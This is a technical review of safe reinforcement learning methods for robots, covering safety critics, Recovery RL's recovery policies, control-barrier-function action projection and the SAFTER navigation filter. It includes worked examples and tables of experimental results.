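The fourth assumption is often false. The braking car, for example, can get so close to the wall that every action leads to a crash at the next step. Even when the assumption holds, it may guarantee very little, since a 1% chance of staying upright satisfies it.

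The proof depends heavily on the second assumption, which rules out small risks. It requires any action that could cause an immediate failure to score above the threshold, so the actions that pass carry no immediate risk and the policy can repeat them any number of times. With a discount of 0.7, the probability of immediate failure would have to exceed ε/0.7, or about 14%, because the critic scores a 12% chance at only 8.4%. Noisy systems rarely satisfy this assumption. The drunk spider's chance of stumbling into the lava presumably shrinks gradually with its distance from the pit, so in some places the risk lies between zero and 10%.

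### A critic made stale by the policy alone

Small risks matter because a policy can learn to repeat them. Suppose each step a robot takes along the edge of a pit carries an 8% risk of falling in. The robot can move away at any time, and then it is safe. The threshold is 10%, and for simplicity the critic has no discount.

During pre-training, the policy sometimes takes a step along the edge but almost always moves away afterwards. The critic correctly learns that such a step has a total risk of about 8% under this policy. Fine-tuning then rewards the robot for reaching a place ten steps further along the edge. The critic still scores each step at about 8%, so the mask allows it. The robot's chance of surviving all ten steps is 0.92¹⁰, or about 43%, so it falls in about 57% of the time.

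The pit, the robot and the critic's weights are the same as before. Only the policy has changed, and with it the future actions that the Bellman equation should account for. The Lagrange term doesn't help, because scores of 8% are below the threshold and make ν fall. A critic trained on the new behaviour would score the last step at 8%, the one before it at 15% and the first at 57%, so it would reject every step except the last. With SQRL's discount of 0.7, the old critic would still accept the first step, scoring it at 5.6%, and the retrained one would still reject it, at 15.5%.

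Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, give a general formula for how such risks add up. Their filter compares the proposed action with a backup policy, and rejects it if it is riskier than the backup's own action by more than a margin η. Apart from a cap that matters only for large errors, they prove that

failure probability of the filtered policy ≤ estimated risk of the backup policy + (η + σ)/(1 − γ),

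where both risks are discounted and measured from the start of a run. The term σ allows for a critic that underestimates risk, and 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of steps that count. With γ = 0.9, η = 0.08 and an accurate critic, the last term is 0.8, the same as adding up ten risks of 8%.

If η and σ are both zero, the filtered policy is at least as safe as the backup policy is estimated to be, whatever the task policy proposes. Beside the pit, such a filter would reject every step along the edge, because moving away carries no risk. Rejecting the task policy's action gains little in states where the backup policy would probably fail as well, and Wagener and colleagues add that a fixed limit on the score, as in SQRL, can be too conservative in those states.

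### Critics for a fixed safety policy

Wagener and colleagues' critic estimates what would happen if the backup policy took over, so changing the task policy doesn't change what the critic is meant to predict. Other critics assume the best possible later actions. *Safe Score Matching* (2026) distinguishes the two approaches by defining one safety value for a given policy and another for the optimal policy. FAITH, covered in a later section, also has a critic that doesn't depend on the task policy.

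Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert (2025), in *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed*, froze both a safety policy and its critics while a new policy learned to reach goals. They tested this on two simulated systems that fail without active control, a drone and a cart balancing a pole. The safety policy takes over when the critics predict that returning to a stable state would take too long or, in some versions, that the system would come too close to failing. Each prediction is an average over the worst 10% of outcomes.

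The cart made at most 27 mistakes in 500,000 training steps, and the drone made at most 7 in a million. Some runs had none. The drone reached almost as many goals as it did without a filter, but the cart reached only about 70% of its goals, compared with 98% without a filter.

The number of mistakes depended mainly on the pre-training. With one of the cart's safety policies, all three runs were free of mistakes, while the worst safety policy led to more than 25 mistakes. Every mistake on the cart happened after the safety policy had taken over, so the switch had come too late. In a typical case, the critics disagreed sharply just before the failure, a sign that they had too little pre-training data from that region. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues suggest using this disagreement to switch earlier, or continuing to train the safety policy, which would then no longer be frozen.

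A fixed safety policy can worsen the gaps in the data. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) points out that a critic trained on a safety policy's own actions rarely sees the task-oriented actions it must later score. If a safety policy never grasps a bag, for example, its critic learns little about the risks of dragging one across a table.

Chen and colleagues observed a related failure on a simulated race track. They computed a fixed safety critic and controller from a simplified model of a car, and used them to filter a policy that was learning to race. At first the car drove at less than 10 km/h, because the controller braked hard whenever the safety margin became small. It still completed nearly 80% of a lap, compared with just over 5% without the filter. As the policy learned to drive faster without triggering the filter, the car began to complete less of the lap.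 At higher speeds, the car lost traction and spun when the controller braked fully and steered towards the centre. The simplified model had always been inaccurate at those speeds, but this had not mattered while the policy drove slowly.

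## Recovery RL: a second policy that takes over near danger

With SQRL, a robot near danger can choose only among the actions its task policy proposes, and a policy that has learned to walk fast may not propose any that prevent a fall. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) adds a recovery policy that takes over near danger. The task policy then trains on reward alone, without a cost term or a Lagrange multiplier.

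In one Recovery RL test task, a simulated gripper has to lift a red block out from among other blocks, and a violation occurs if any block tilts by 15° or more. The reward is −1 per step until the gripper lifts the red block. A violation ends the episode, so toppling a block stops the deductions just as a success does. Training on this reward doesn't teach the task policy to keep the blocks upright and may even teach it to knock them over, so the rest of the system has to prevent violations.

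### How the two policies share control

The method has four steps:

1. The designers record examples of violations. These don't have to show the task succeeding. For the block task, a simple controller moved the gripper towards the red block and added random noise close to it, which made toppling likely. Of the 20,000 recorded transitions, 363 contained a violation.
2. A safety critic learns from these data with SQRL's equation, and the recovery policy learns to choose actions that the critic scores as low-risk.
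3. During task training, the critic scores each action the task policy proposes. If the score is at most ε, the robot executes the action. Otherwise the recovery policy chooses one.
4. The task policy, the recovery policy and the critic all keep training on the new experience.

The critic estimates the risk of the task and recovery policies acting together, because both control the robot. It therefore assigns a high risk to an action if the robot would often fail afterward, even with the recovery policy's help.

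Thananjeyan and colleagues tuned the critic's discount and threshold for each task. In a maze, they used a discount of 0.5 and a threshold of 0.15, so even a perfect critic would flag an inevitable collision at most two steps ahead.

Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), who propose *RECREG*, a more recent method for small finite problems, object to scoring the two policies together. If the task policy tends to take risks later, the critic counts those risks against the present action even when the recovery policy could have prevented them, so the filter may intervene unnecessarily. Like Wagener and colleagues' method, *RECREG* scores an action by what would happen if the recovery policy took over immediately afterwards.

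### Relabelling the stored action

When the recovery policy takes over, the robot executes its action instead of the one the task policy proposed. Recovery RL trains the safety critic and the recovery policy on the executed action, since they have to learn what the robot's movements do. It trains the task policy on a relabelled record, which pairs the proposed action with the reward and next state that the recovery action produced.

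Suppose the braking car is close to the wall, and the task policy assigns a value of 5 to holding speed and 3 to coasting. It proposes holding speed, the filter brakes instead, and the result is worth 1. If the record contains the executed action, the task policy learns that braking is worth 1. Its estimate for holding speed stays at 5 because no record contains that action in that state, so it keeps proposing to hold speed and the filter keeps braking. With relabelling, the estimate for holding speed falls to 1 and the policy tries coasting.

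The relabelled record accurately describes the filtered environment, though not the car itself. In the block task, the gripper rarely succeeded without relabelling.

Goodall and Belardinelli doubt that relabelling is enough. They argue that a policy can still get stuck on unsafe proposals that earned a high reward early in training, when an inaccurate filter let them through. Their update sets the value of every rejected action to zero and also learns from the executed action. This requires rewards that are never negative. In the block task, every step has a reward of -1, so zero would be the best possible value and a designer would first have to shift the rewards. Their method met its safety target in almost all of their small test problems, while Recovery RL and the other methods they tested were less consistent. Their method and Recovery RL also use different critics, so the comparison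 doesn't isolate the effect of relabelling.

*SEVI* (Shithil and Liu, 2026) and *Failure-Aware RL* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) instead train the task policy on the executed action, and their robots still learn. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also recommends training a critic on the executed action, not only on the proposed one. Both robot systems train the task policy on successful demonstrations as well, so it may have fewer bad proposals to unlearn.

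The choice also depends on the learning algorithm. In *SafeExplorer*, Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026) consider relabelling sound for algorithms that, like Recovery RL's, learn the values of actions from stored records. They argue that it biases PPO, which adjusts the probabilities of actions it has just tried. This is debatable because, in their version, the recovery policy takes over in certain states regardless of what the task policy proposes. The proposal then has no effect on the outcome, so its contributions to the update should average out to zero, adding noise but no bias.

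### Results, and what the ratio conceals

Thananjeyan and colleagues tested Recovery RL in six simulated domains, with ten random seeds each. Three involve moving a point around obstacles or through a maze, and a fourth has a maze that the agent sees only through camera images. The other two are the block task and a version of it in which a second arm moves in and out of the workspace.

The experiments also included three seeds on a real surgical robot, the da Vinci Research Kit. The robot had to use overhead images to bring the tip of its arm within 2 mm of a target without touching any obstacles.

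They measured performance by the ratio

(successes + 1) / (violations + 1),

counted from the start of task training. Recovery RL's ratio was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method in simulation and about 3 times on the robot. The simulations included five earlier safe-learning methods, one of them SQRL. The robot comparison had only a Lagrangian method and an unconstrained one. Every method with a safety critic started from the same pre-trained critic, so Recovery RL's advantage over those methods came from how it used the critic.

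Agents with the same ratio can differ greatly in safety. An agent with 99 successes and 9 violations scores 10, and so does one with 999 successes and 99 violations, although it has eleven times as many violations. An agent that never moves scores 1, the same as one with 500 successes and 500 violations. The ratio is also very sensitive when violations are rare. With 199 successes, a single violation halves the score from 200 to 100, so one method can score several times higher than another because of only a few violations.

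The separate counts of successes and violations are more informative. Recovery RL was among the safest methods in every simulated domain, though not always the safest. Where another method had fewer violations, that method also had fewer successes. With the moving arm in the workspace, at least one other method succeeded more often than Recovery RL.

The ratio also excludes violations in the pre-training data. On the surgical robot, 649 of the 6,000 recorded transitions contained one. Daneshmand and colleagues calculated the effect of counting pre-training falls for their own method, which uses a pre-trained recovery policy on three simulated robots. During task training, the method reduced falls by factors of about 255, 43 and 21 compared with plain PPO. Including the falls from training the recovery policy lowered these factors to 21, 2.0 and 2.8. If several tasks share the same recovery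 policy, it adds fewer falls per task.

### Two kinds of recovery policy

Thananjeyan and colleagues built the recovery policy in two ways. The model-free version is a network that learns to output the action with the lowest critic score. The model-based version learns the dynamics and uses them to simulate many action sequences, each 15 steps long in the block task. It executes the first action of the sequence with the lowest total critic score, then plans again.

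Both versions did well in the navigation domains. In the two block tasks, the model-based version clearly outperformed the earlier methods, but the model-free version did much less well. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest that planning compensates for errors in the critic. This is plausible because a single action with a falsely low score can mislead the model-free policy directly, whereas the planner sums scores over 15 predicted steps.

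The paper did not test this explanation, and the two versions also used different settings. In the plain block task, the model-based version used a discount of 0.85 and a threshold of 0.35, so a perfect critic would reject an action that made a violation certain within six steps. The model-free version used 0.75 and 0.25, which lowered the limit to four steps. With the moving arm, the limits were eight steps for the model-based version and six for the model-free version. Some of the model-based version's advantage may therefore come from taking over earlier.

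### What happens when the safety components stop learning

Because its safety components keep learning, Recovery RL doesn't use a frozen filter. But one of its ablations, experiments that remove a single part of a method, comes close to a direct test of freezing. Thananjeyan and colleagues ran these experiments only on the plain block task:

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| No pre-training of the critic and recovery policy | Much worse performance |
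| No updates to either during task training | A much smaller loss |
| No relabelling | Few task successes |
| 1,000 recorded transitions instead of 20,000 | Still good performance |

So most of the benefit came from what the safety components had learned before task training began. They needed little data to learn it. If the smaller dataset had the same share of violations as the full one, only about 18 of its transitions were violations.

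The dynamics did not change in any of these tests. The gripper, the blocks and the rule for what counted as a violation were the same in the recorded data as in task training. The ablation therefore measures how much worse a filter performs when it isn't updated on new experience under unchanged dynamics. It doesn't show how the frozen components would have performed with heavier blocks or a weaker gripper. It also froze the critic and the recovery policy together, so it's unclear which of them benefited more from the updates.

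Even with fixed dynamics, the result may not carry over to other tasks. Recovery RL's critic estimates risk under the current task policy, so a frozen critic can become inaccurate when that policy changes, as in the pit example. This may rarely have happened in the block task.

Freezing the critic and the recovery policy also helps the task policy, because each update to either one changes the filtered environment, and older relabelled records then reflect a filter that no longer exists. Thananjeyan and colleagues point out that the usual theory of policy improvement applies if the filtered environment stays fixed after pre-training, but they have no corresponding analysis for the version that keeps updating.

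*Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter* (Sue, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) tests a filter with task policies that were not used in its training. The filter's critic gives scores that don't depend on the task policy. In a simulated car that can only steer, the filter prevented every violation with three of four new policies, including one that acted at random. With the fourth, 98.8% of episodes were safe.

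A change in the dynamics caused much more trouble for the same kind of filter. Sue and colleagues trained one in simulation to keep a soft silicone limb from bending more than 30°, but the simulator's predictions were typically off by about 15°. In theory, the filter's threshold should have been 0. On the real limb, they had to raise it to 90 to keep the limb within bounds, which made the filter very conservative.

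Later designers freeze the recovery policy for practical reasons. Shithil and Liu train theirs on human demonstrations of recovery and don't let it explore on the robot, because it acts close to failure, where a bad action can break something. Li and colleagues stop training theirs when fine-tuning begins, because they have too few examples of failure to learn from. They report that this made exploration safer.

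Li and colleagues' system also reduces the problem of a changing task policy. It uses a world model, a network that predicts the next few states and whether they contain a failure, instead of a critic whose estimates reflect an old policy. The model's weights are frozen, but at each step it simulates what the current task policy would do, so its predictions can change with the policy. On a real robot arm, the complete method reduced failures that needed human help by 73% on average. However, the model predicts only a short way ahead, and its predictions still rely on the dynamics matching those in its training data.

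*MESA* (2021) extends Recovery RL to new environments. It first trains a critic on data from several environments so that the critic can adapt quickly. It then adjusts the critic with recorded data from the new environment, uses the same data to train a recovery policy, and keeps updating both safety components while the robot learns its task. MESA therefore requires data from the changed robot or setting before task training starts.

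### Failed detection and failed recovery

A filter with a recovery policy can fail because the critic passes a dangerous action, or because the critic rejects the action but the recovery policy can't prevent the violation. To tell these failures apart, Thananjeyan and colleagues counted how many violations happened while the recovery policy was active. The table leaves out the two simplest navigation domains, where violations were very rare.

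| Domain | Model-free recovery | Model-based recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Maze | 83% | 86% |
| Maze from images | 72% | 58% |
| Block task | 95% | 98% |
| Block task with moving arm | 55% | 27% |
| Surgical robot | 0% | not tested |

In most of the simulated domains, the critic had usually detected the danger before the violation. Thananjeyan and colleagues find this encouraging, because a robot with a weak recovery policy could call a human instead. However, the human would need enough time to respond. In the maze, the warning came about two steps ahead, so a person could help only if the robot could first stop safely.

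They also note that these figures include late detections among the failed recoveries. If a filter first brakes when the car is 8 m from the wall and moving at 10 m/s, the recovery policy is in control when the car crashes, but no recovery policy could have prevented the crash. One could separate the two cases in a simulator by restarting from the moment of the switch and searching for any sequence of actions that avoids the violation.

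On the surgical robot, the pattern was reversed. The recovery policy was not active during any of the violations, so the critic had failed to detect the danger each time, and a better recovery policy would not have helped.

Shithil and Liu provide more evidence that detection can be the main problem on real hardware. In experiments where a robot arm learned to plug in a USB connector, they kept the recovery policy the same and changed only the critic and the switching rule. With a critic like SQRL's, unsafe events averaged 35 per three-hour session. Their own critic also estimates how much evidence supports its score, and the recovery policy takes over if the evidence is too weak. This reduced the average to 15.

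Both critics became less accurate at telling safe attempts from unsafe ones when the researchers rearranged the cables and added distracting objects. The SQRL-style critic's accuracy fell from 70% to 58%, where guessing would give 50%, and Shithil and Liu's fell from 84% to 74%. Identifying unreliable scores therefore reduced the loss of accuracy in unfamiliar scenes but did not prevent it.

Daneshmand and colleagues use frozen recovery policies that take over whenever a simulated robot strays too far from its normal upright posture. This trigger doesn't depend on a learned critic, which could miss the danger, but the recovery policy can still fail. In replays from one training run per robot, the recovery policy for the four-legged Ant succeeded in only 70% to 91% of its attempts, compared with 97% to 100% for the other two robots.

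Daneshmand and colleagues then trained a PPO policy with Recovery RL's relabelling and these recovery policies. Falls dropped from about 17,500 without recovery to about 1,800 on a simulated Unitree Go1, another four-legged robot, but rose from about 38,000 to 52,000 on the Ant. They attribute the increase to a cycle in which the task policy keeps returning to dangerous states, the recovery policy keeps failing there, and the task policy never learns to avoid them.

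To address this, they make the task policy imitate the recovery policy's actions, but only from attempts that succeeded. Together with their other changes to PPO, this reduced the Ant's falls to fewer than 900. When they switched the recovery policy off, the trained Ant still fell far less often than one trained with plain PPO. Like SQRL's Lagrange term, the method puts some of the safe behaviour back into the task policy's weights. For designers who would rather keep safety separate, they recommend measuring a recovery policy's success rate before task training begins.

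## SAFTER and action projection: correcting each action before it is executed

Action projection changes a proposed action only as much as the safety condition requires, whereas a recovery policy takes control away from the task policy altogether. For example, a robot heading for a wall at an angle slows its approach but keeps its speed along the wall. The usual tool for deciding which actions to permit is a control barrier function, the function h that is non-negative in a safe region.

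### The barrier condition and the nearest permitted action

Suppose the state x changes at the rate

dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u,

where u is the action, f describes the motion that happens without any action, and g describes how the action alters it. The filter permits u only if

dh/dt = ∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −αh(x).

∇h is the gradient of h, and α is a positive number the designer chooses. Far inside the safe region, h is large, so it may fall quickly. At the boundary, h is zero and may not fall, so the state can't cross. Requiring that h never fall would also keep the robot safe, but Guerrier and colleagues point out that this would get in the way of the task, because the robot could never give up any safety margin.

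The definition in *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) adds a requirement that matters later in this section: h counts as a control barrier function only if some available action meets the condition in every state. Among the permitted actions, the filter picks the one nearest to the task policy's proposal:

u_safe = the u that minimises ‖u − u_task‖², subject to the condition above.

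The condition is linear in u, so this is a quadratic program. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, developed this combination with cars in mind.

Suppose a robot is 2 m from a wall and its action u is its speed towards the wall. If h is the distance p, then dh/dt = −u, and with α set to 0.5 per second the condition becomes u ≤ 0.5p. At 2 m, the speed limit is therefore 1 m/s. The filter leaves a proposed speed of 0.8 m/s unchanged and reduces a proposed 1.5 m/s or 3 m/s to 1 m/s. If the policy keeps proposing speeds above the limit, the robot's distance follows 2e^(−t/2), so it never reaches the wall. It is 0.74 m away after two seconds and 0.27 m away after four.

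### Action aliasing

The proposals of 1.5 and 3 m/s lead to the same movement and reward. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) calls this action aliasing. It does not reduce safety, but removes information that the task policy needs in order to learn.

Let θ be a weight in the policy. By the chain rule, its effect on the total reward J through this one action is

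dJ/dθ = (dJ/du_safe) × (du_safe/du_task) × (du_task/dθ).

The middle factor is 1 for proposals below 1 m/s, which the filter leaves unchanged, and 0 for proposals above 1 m/s, which the filter reduces to 1 m/s. Suppose the best speed at this distance is 0.4 m/s because the robot has to turn before it reaches the wall. A policy that proposes 3 m/s then gets no gradient towards slowing down, however much reward it is losing.

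With several action dimensions, only part of the gradient vanishes. If the robot can also move sideways, the filter turns a proposal of (3, 0.5) into (1, 0.5), and the policy can still learn to change its sideways speed. The derivative of the projection onto a flat boundary is the matrix I − nnᵀ, where n is the unit vector perpendicular to the boundary. This matrix removes the part of the gradient along n and keeps the rest. At a corner, where two conditions bind at once, the derivative removes more of the gradient.

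Random exploration helps only when the policy's proposals are near the limit. A policy that varies its proposals around 1.1 m/s will sometimes try 0.9 m/s and learn whether that is better, but one that varies them slightly around 3 m/s always gets the same result.

### Two early systems

Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, added a projection to a policy network as a final "safety layer". Their layer doesn't need a hand-written barrier function. It predicts a measured quantity c, such as a temperature or a distance, one step ahead:

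c(s′) ≈ c(s) + k(s) · a,

where a small neural network supplies the sensitivities k(s). If the prediction exceeds the limit C, the layer subtracts just enough of k from the action:

a_safe = a − λk, with λ = max(0, (c + k · a − C)/(k · k)).

This formula is exact when at most one limit binds at a time. It takes about three lines of code.

They trained the prediction network on 1,000 episodes of random actions per task and then froze it, because further training brought no benefit. The filter therefore stayed fixed while the policy improved from random behaviour to competence. They tested it on four simulated tasks, two in which a ball chases a target inside a box and two in which a spaceship flies between walls. With ten random seeds per task, the filtered policy never violated a constraint in the test episodes that followed each training episode. When they instead penalised the policy for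 approaching the walls, it committed many violations. The filter also sped up learning. In the spaceship tasks, where touching a wall ended the episode, only the filtered policy learned to reach the target.

Dalal and colleagues chose tasks that suited a one-step prediction because the effects of an action appear quickly, and they set the limits slightly inside the real walls to leave room for inertia. They found that a more accurate prediction network didn't always make a better filter. Training on data in which the random action stayed the same for a whole episode gave lower prediction errors but worse protection than training on data in which it changed at every step.

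*End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions* (Cheng, Orosz and colleagues, 2019) combines a barrier function with a dynamics model that is re-estimated during training, so the filter changes as training proceeds. A second network learns to reproduce the filter's past corrections, and the system adds that network's output to the policy's next proposed action, so that each round of training starts from the action the robot actually executed.

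On a simulated pendulum that had to stay within one radian of upright, the filter held an early policy at the edge of the safe region. In a representative run, the filter made no corrections by the last round, because the learned part of the system now behaved safely without it. This was easier than usual because the task also rewarded staying upright.

### Projection in the environment or in the policy

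A designer can treat the projection as part of the environment or as part of the policy. The robot executes the same safe action either way, but the learning algorithm gets different information.

If the projection is treated as part of the environment, the task policy trains in the filtered environment. The critic (here the network that estimates future reward, not a safety critic) scores the proposed action and must learn the filter's effect from data. Recovery RL relabels its records on the same principle. If the projection is treated as part of the policy, the critic scores the executed action, and the algorithm passes the gradient back through the projection using the derivative given above.

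Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable reward is the same whether the filter is treated as part of the environment or part of the policy. The proof doesn't cover how much the filter itself reduces reward. For some algorithms, even the training is identical. A2C, for example, uses a stochastic policy and a critic that scores only states, so its updates are the same in both cases.

The placement of the projection does matter for algorithms with a deterministic policy, such as TD3. With the projection in the environment, a perfect critic's score would be flat beyond the limit, the same for 1.5 and 3 m/s. A real critic's errors can leave enough slope for the policy to move out of this flat region. With the projection in the policy, the projection's derivative is exactly zero in the blocked direction, regardless of the critic. Markgraf and colleagues therefore expected action aliasing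 to do more harm when the projection is in the policy.

They also compared three remedies, all based on the squared distance between the proposed and the safe action, multiplied by a weight w. In the wall example with w = 1, this term is 0.25 for a proposal of 1.5 m/s and 4 for a proposal of 3 m/s, so the two proposals are no longer equivalent.

- **Reward penalty.** With the projection in the environment, the designer subtracts the cost from the reward. The critic then also learns which actions lead to corrections later on.
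- **Distance loss.** With the projection in the policy, the designer adds the cost directly to the policy's training loss. This pulls an unsafe proposal towards the limit, but the pull fades to nothing as the proposal gets there. The policy can end up stuck at 1 m/s when 0.4 would be better.
- **Penalty critic.** A second critic learns the long-run sum of these costs from the proposed actions. It can move proposals past the limit and into the interior of the safe set. Markgraf and colleagues introduced this remedy.

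The experiments used a pendulum, a simulated quadrotor, a navigation task with three obstacles, and a building whose battery and heat pump the policy controls. The table gives average returns with TD3, where values closer to zero are better. For each remedy it shows only the best result from four weights, which somewhat overstates the remedies' performance. Returns also varied widely between runs.

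| Task | In environment | With reward penalty | In policy | With distance loss | With penalty critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −8.1 | −7.5 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −49.3 | −44.3 |
| Navigation | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 | −31.0 |
| Building | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −13.6 | −12.6 |

Without a remedy, projection in the policy did clearly worse than projection in the environment on three of the four tasks, and several training runs failed to converge. With a remedy, it did as well or better. The distance loss did best in navigation, where the shortest route runs right along the obstacles and the best action usually lies on the limit anyway. Passing gradients through the projection took about 4 to 12 times as much computing time.

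Projection in the environment is the simpler starting point for a team that wants to fine-tune an existing policy behind a frozen filter. It leaves the learning algorithm unchanged, and it did reasonably well on every task without a penalty weight to tune.

### SAFTER's backup trajectory

The robot in the wall example can change its speed instantly. Suppose it can slow down by at most 0.2 m/s². At 2 m from the wall and 1 m/s, it still meets the condition u ≤ 0.5p, but it needs 1²/(2 × 0.2) = 2.5 m to stop. A moment later, the filter will require more deceleration than the motors can produce. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem, in which safety conditions and actuator limits conflict, so the quadratic program has no solution.

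The braking car's barrier function avoids the problem by including the stopping distance. That requires a formula, and there isn't one for a four-legged robot among scattered obstacles. *SAFTER* (Cinun and Hu, 2026) instead predicts the stop. The name stands for "safety-aware filtering through explicit recoverability".

Cinun and Hu use a Unitree Go2 robot. A frozen walking controller moves its legs, and the task policy chooses its forward speed, sideways speed and turning rate ten times a second. The policy receives the direction of the goal and distance measurements from 120 laser beams with a range of 5 m. They specified the filter by hand, and its parameters stay fixed during and after training.

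At each step the filter works through the following calculation:

1. It simulates a backup trajectory in which the robot, starting from its current speed, receives a command to stop. In the model, the commanded speed decays by a factor of e every eighth of a second, so a robot moving straight ahead at 2 m/s travels another 0.25 m.
2. It checks the robot's clearance from every laser point at 20 moments over the next four seconds, which makes 2,400 checks.
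3. It checks that the robot ends in a state where it can safely stay. This terminal condition demands an extra 0.6 m of clearance on all sides.
4. It adds conditions for the robot's current clearance and for its speed limits, and merges everything into a single score.

The merging uses a smooth version of the minimum,

softmin(c₁, …, c_N) = −(1/κ) log Σ e^(−κcᵢ),

which is never larger than the true minimum. If the merged score is non-negative, every individual condition therefore holds. The price is some extra caution. With κ = 50 and the 2,760 clearance conditions, the score can be up to log(2,760)/50, or about 0.16, below the true minimum.

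Because there is now one score, there is only one barrier condition, of the form a · u + b ≥ 0. The nearest permitted action then has a closed form:

u_safe = u_task + a × max(0, −(a · u_task + b)) / ‖a‖².

In the wall example, a = −1 and b = 1. If the task policy proposes 3 m/s, a · u_task + b is −2, so the correction is −1 × 2/1 = −2 and the robot moves at 1 m/s. SAFTER applies the formula to a target that the actual command follows with a short lag, which lets the filter account for the speed limits.

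The closed form matters mostly for training, where the filter has to correct the actions of many simulated robots at once. For a batch of 100, SAFTER took 2.5 milliseconds, while a quadratic program with all the conditions listed separately took 2.5 seconds.

### What the theorem covers

Cinun and Hu prove that if the merged score starts non-negative and the filter enforces its condition continuously, the score stays non-negative. The modelled robot then avoids the obstacles, stays within its speed limits, and can carry out the stop at any moment. This result holds for any task policy, as does Hsu and colleagues' theorem for safety filters in general.

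The real filter acts only every 0.1 seconds, during which a robot moving at 2 m/s travels 20 cm, and it checks the backup trajectory only every 0.2 seconds. The theorem doesn't cover these gaps, errors in how the legs follow commands, obstacles the laser can't see, moving obstacles or arbitrary sensor noise.

The theorem's key assumption is that some command always satisfies the merged condition, which the backup trajectory is meant to make likely. This assumption is doubtful in tight spaces. By the dimensions Cinun and Hu give, a robot in the middle of a passage less than about 2 m wide can't meet the terminal condition even when it stands still.

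### Results on new obstacle layouts

The task policy trained from scratch with the filter on, using SAC on five simulated maps. It reached 90% success after about 4.1 million steps, 31% fewer than plain SAC. Training with filters that check only the current clearance took slightly more steps than training without one, so the faster learning seems to come from the predicted stop.

Cinun and Hu then froze the policy as well and changed the obstacles. Low-Shift has more obstacles and swaps the start and goal areas, Medium-Shift has narrower passages, and High-Shift has new obstacle shapes and tighter gaps. They also ran 30 trials on each of two real layouts. The table gives success rates in per cent. SEA-Nav and CBF-RL are earlier robot navigation systems. The "backup filter with solver" uses SAFTER's merged condition but solves the quadratic program numerically.

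| Method | Low-Shift | Medium-Shift | High-Shift | Real map 1 | Real map 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SAC | 34 | 21 | 17 | 10 | 0 |
| Current-clearance filter, closed form | 69 | 48 | 34 | 57 | 17 |
| CBF-RL | 61 | 46 | 31 | 63 | 0 |
| SEA-Nav | 94 | 51 | 0 | 57 | 13 |
| Backup filter with solver | 99 | 75 | 67 | not tested | not tested |
| SAFTER | 99 | 89 | 61 | 73 | 77 |

Both filters with a backup trajectory did much better than the filter without one. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the benefit of prediction, because the terminal condition's extra 0.6 m presumably also kept the robot further from obstacles. The closed form didn't consistently affect success, as SAFTER did better than the numerical version on Medium-Shift but worse on High-Shift. On the first real map, SAFTER had 22 successes and the next best method had 19, a difference that could be luck. On the second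 map, SAFTER had 23 and the next best method had 5.

The constraint did not hold on the harder maps. SAFTER never ran out of time in these simulations, so every unsuccessful run ended in a collision, a fall or contact with the outer wall. These failures occurred in 11% of runs on Medium-Shift and 39% on High-Shift, with the filter running and the robot's body unchanged. Cinun and Hu don't break them down by cause. Possible causes include passages too narrow for the terminal condition and errors by the walking controller.

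### The gradient through the filter

SAFTER puts the projection inside the policy, so the projection's gradient is zero in the blocked direction. Cinun and Hu tested the effect of ignoring this during training by replacing the projection's derivative with the identity, as if every change in the proposed action passed through unaltered. The filter's output stayed the same, but success on High-Shift fell from 61% to 6%.

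The wall example suggests why. The robot is moving at the permitted 1 m/s, and the critic scores a faster approach more highly. The correct derivative is zero, so the proposal stays where it is. With a derivative of 1, every update raises the proposal, because the robot's speed doesn't change and so the critic's gradient stays the same.

This does not contradict Markgraf and colleagues, who found the vanishing gradient harmful. They compared it with a consistent alternative, in which the critic scores the proposed action. Cinun and Hu's altered version scores the executed action but assigns that score to the proposed action. Their experiment shows that this combination works badly, but not that projection belongs inside the policy.

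SAFTER also includes a small penalty for the size of each correction. Without this penalty, collisions and other failures were rarer on all three new maps, falling from 39% to 21% on High-Shift. Cinun and Hu acknowledge that their critic can't assign the penalty properly, because it receives only the executed action. Proposals of 1.5 and 3 m/s are both corrected to 1 m/s, so the critic receives the same action with different penalties. Markgraf and colleagues' penalty critic avoids this problem by scoring the proposed actions.

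### Can a filter hide forgetting?

Anisimov and colleagues warn that a filter could "mask catastrophic forgetting", and action aliasing shows how. Suppose a policy proposes 0.8 m/s at 2 m from the wall, and its developers fine-tune it for speed behind a filter. The reward pushes the proposal up to 1 m/s but has no effect on it beyond that. Updates meant for other situations can then carry the proposal to 3 m/s, with nothing to bring it back, and the robot's movements would look the same during this drift.

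Markgraf and colleagues' experiments include a clear case of a policy that remained unsafe while a filter corrected its actions. After training on the quadrotor task without a penalty, the TD3 policy with projection in the environment still needed an average of 194 corrections per test episode. The highest counts suggest that an episode has 200 steps, so the filter was probably correcting nearly every action. The best actions in this task are mostly safe, so the policy was not gaining reward from its unsafe proposals. A reward penalty cut the corrections to 46. In the navigation task, however, the heaviest penalty raised them from 84 to 97 and lowered the return. These counts don't measure the size of the corrections, so some may have been slight.

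Cinun and Hu tested this more directly by switching the filters off after training. The table shows what share of runs on the training maps failed.

| Method | Filter off | Filter on |
|---|---|---|
| SAFTER | 4.9% | 0.3% |
| CBF-RL | 9.8% | 9.3% |
| SEA-Nav | 10.3% | 8.8% |
| Current-clearance filter, closed form | 20.7% | 8.0% |

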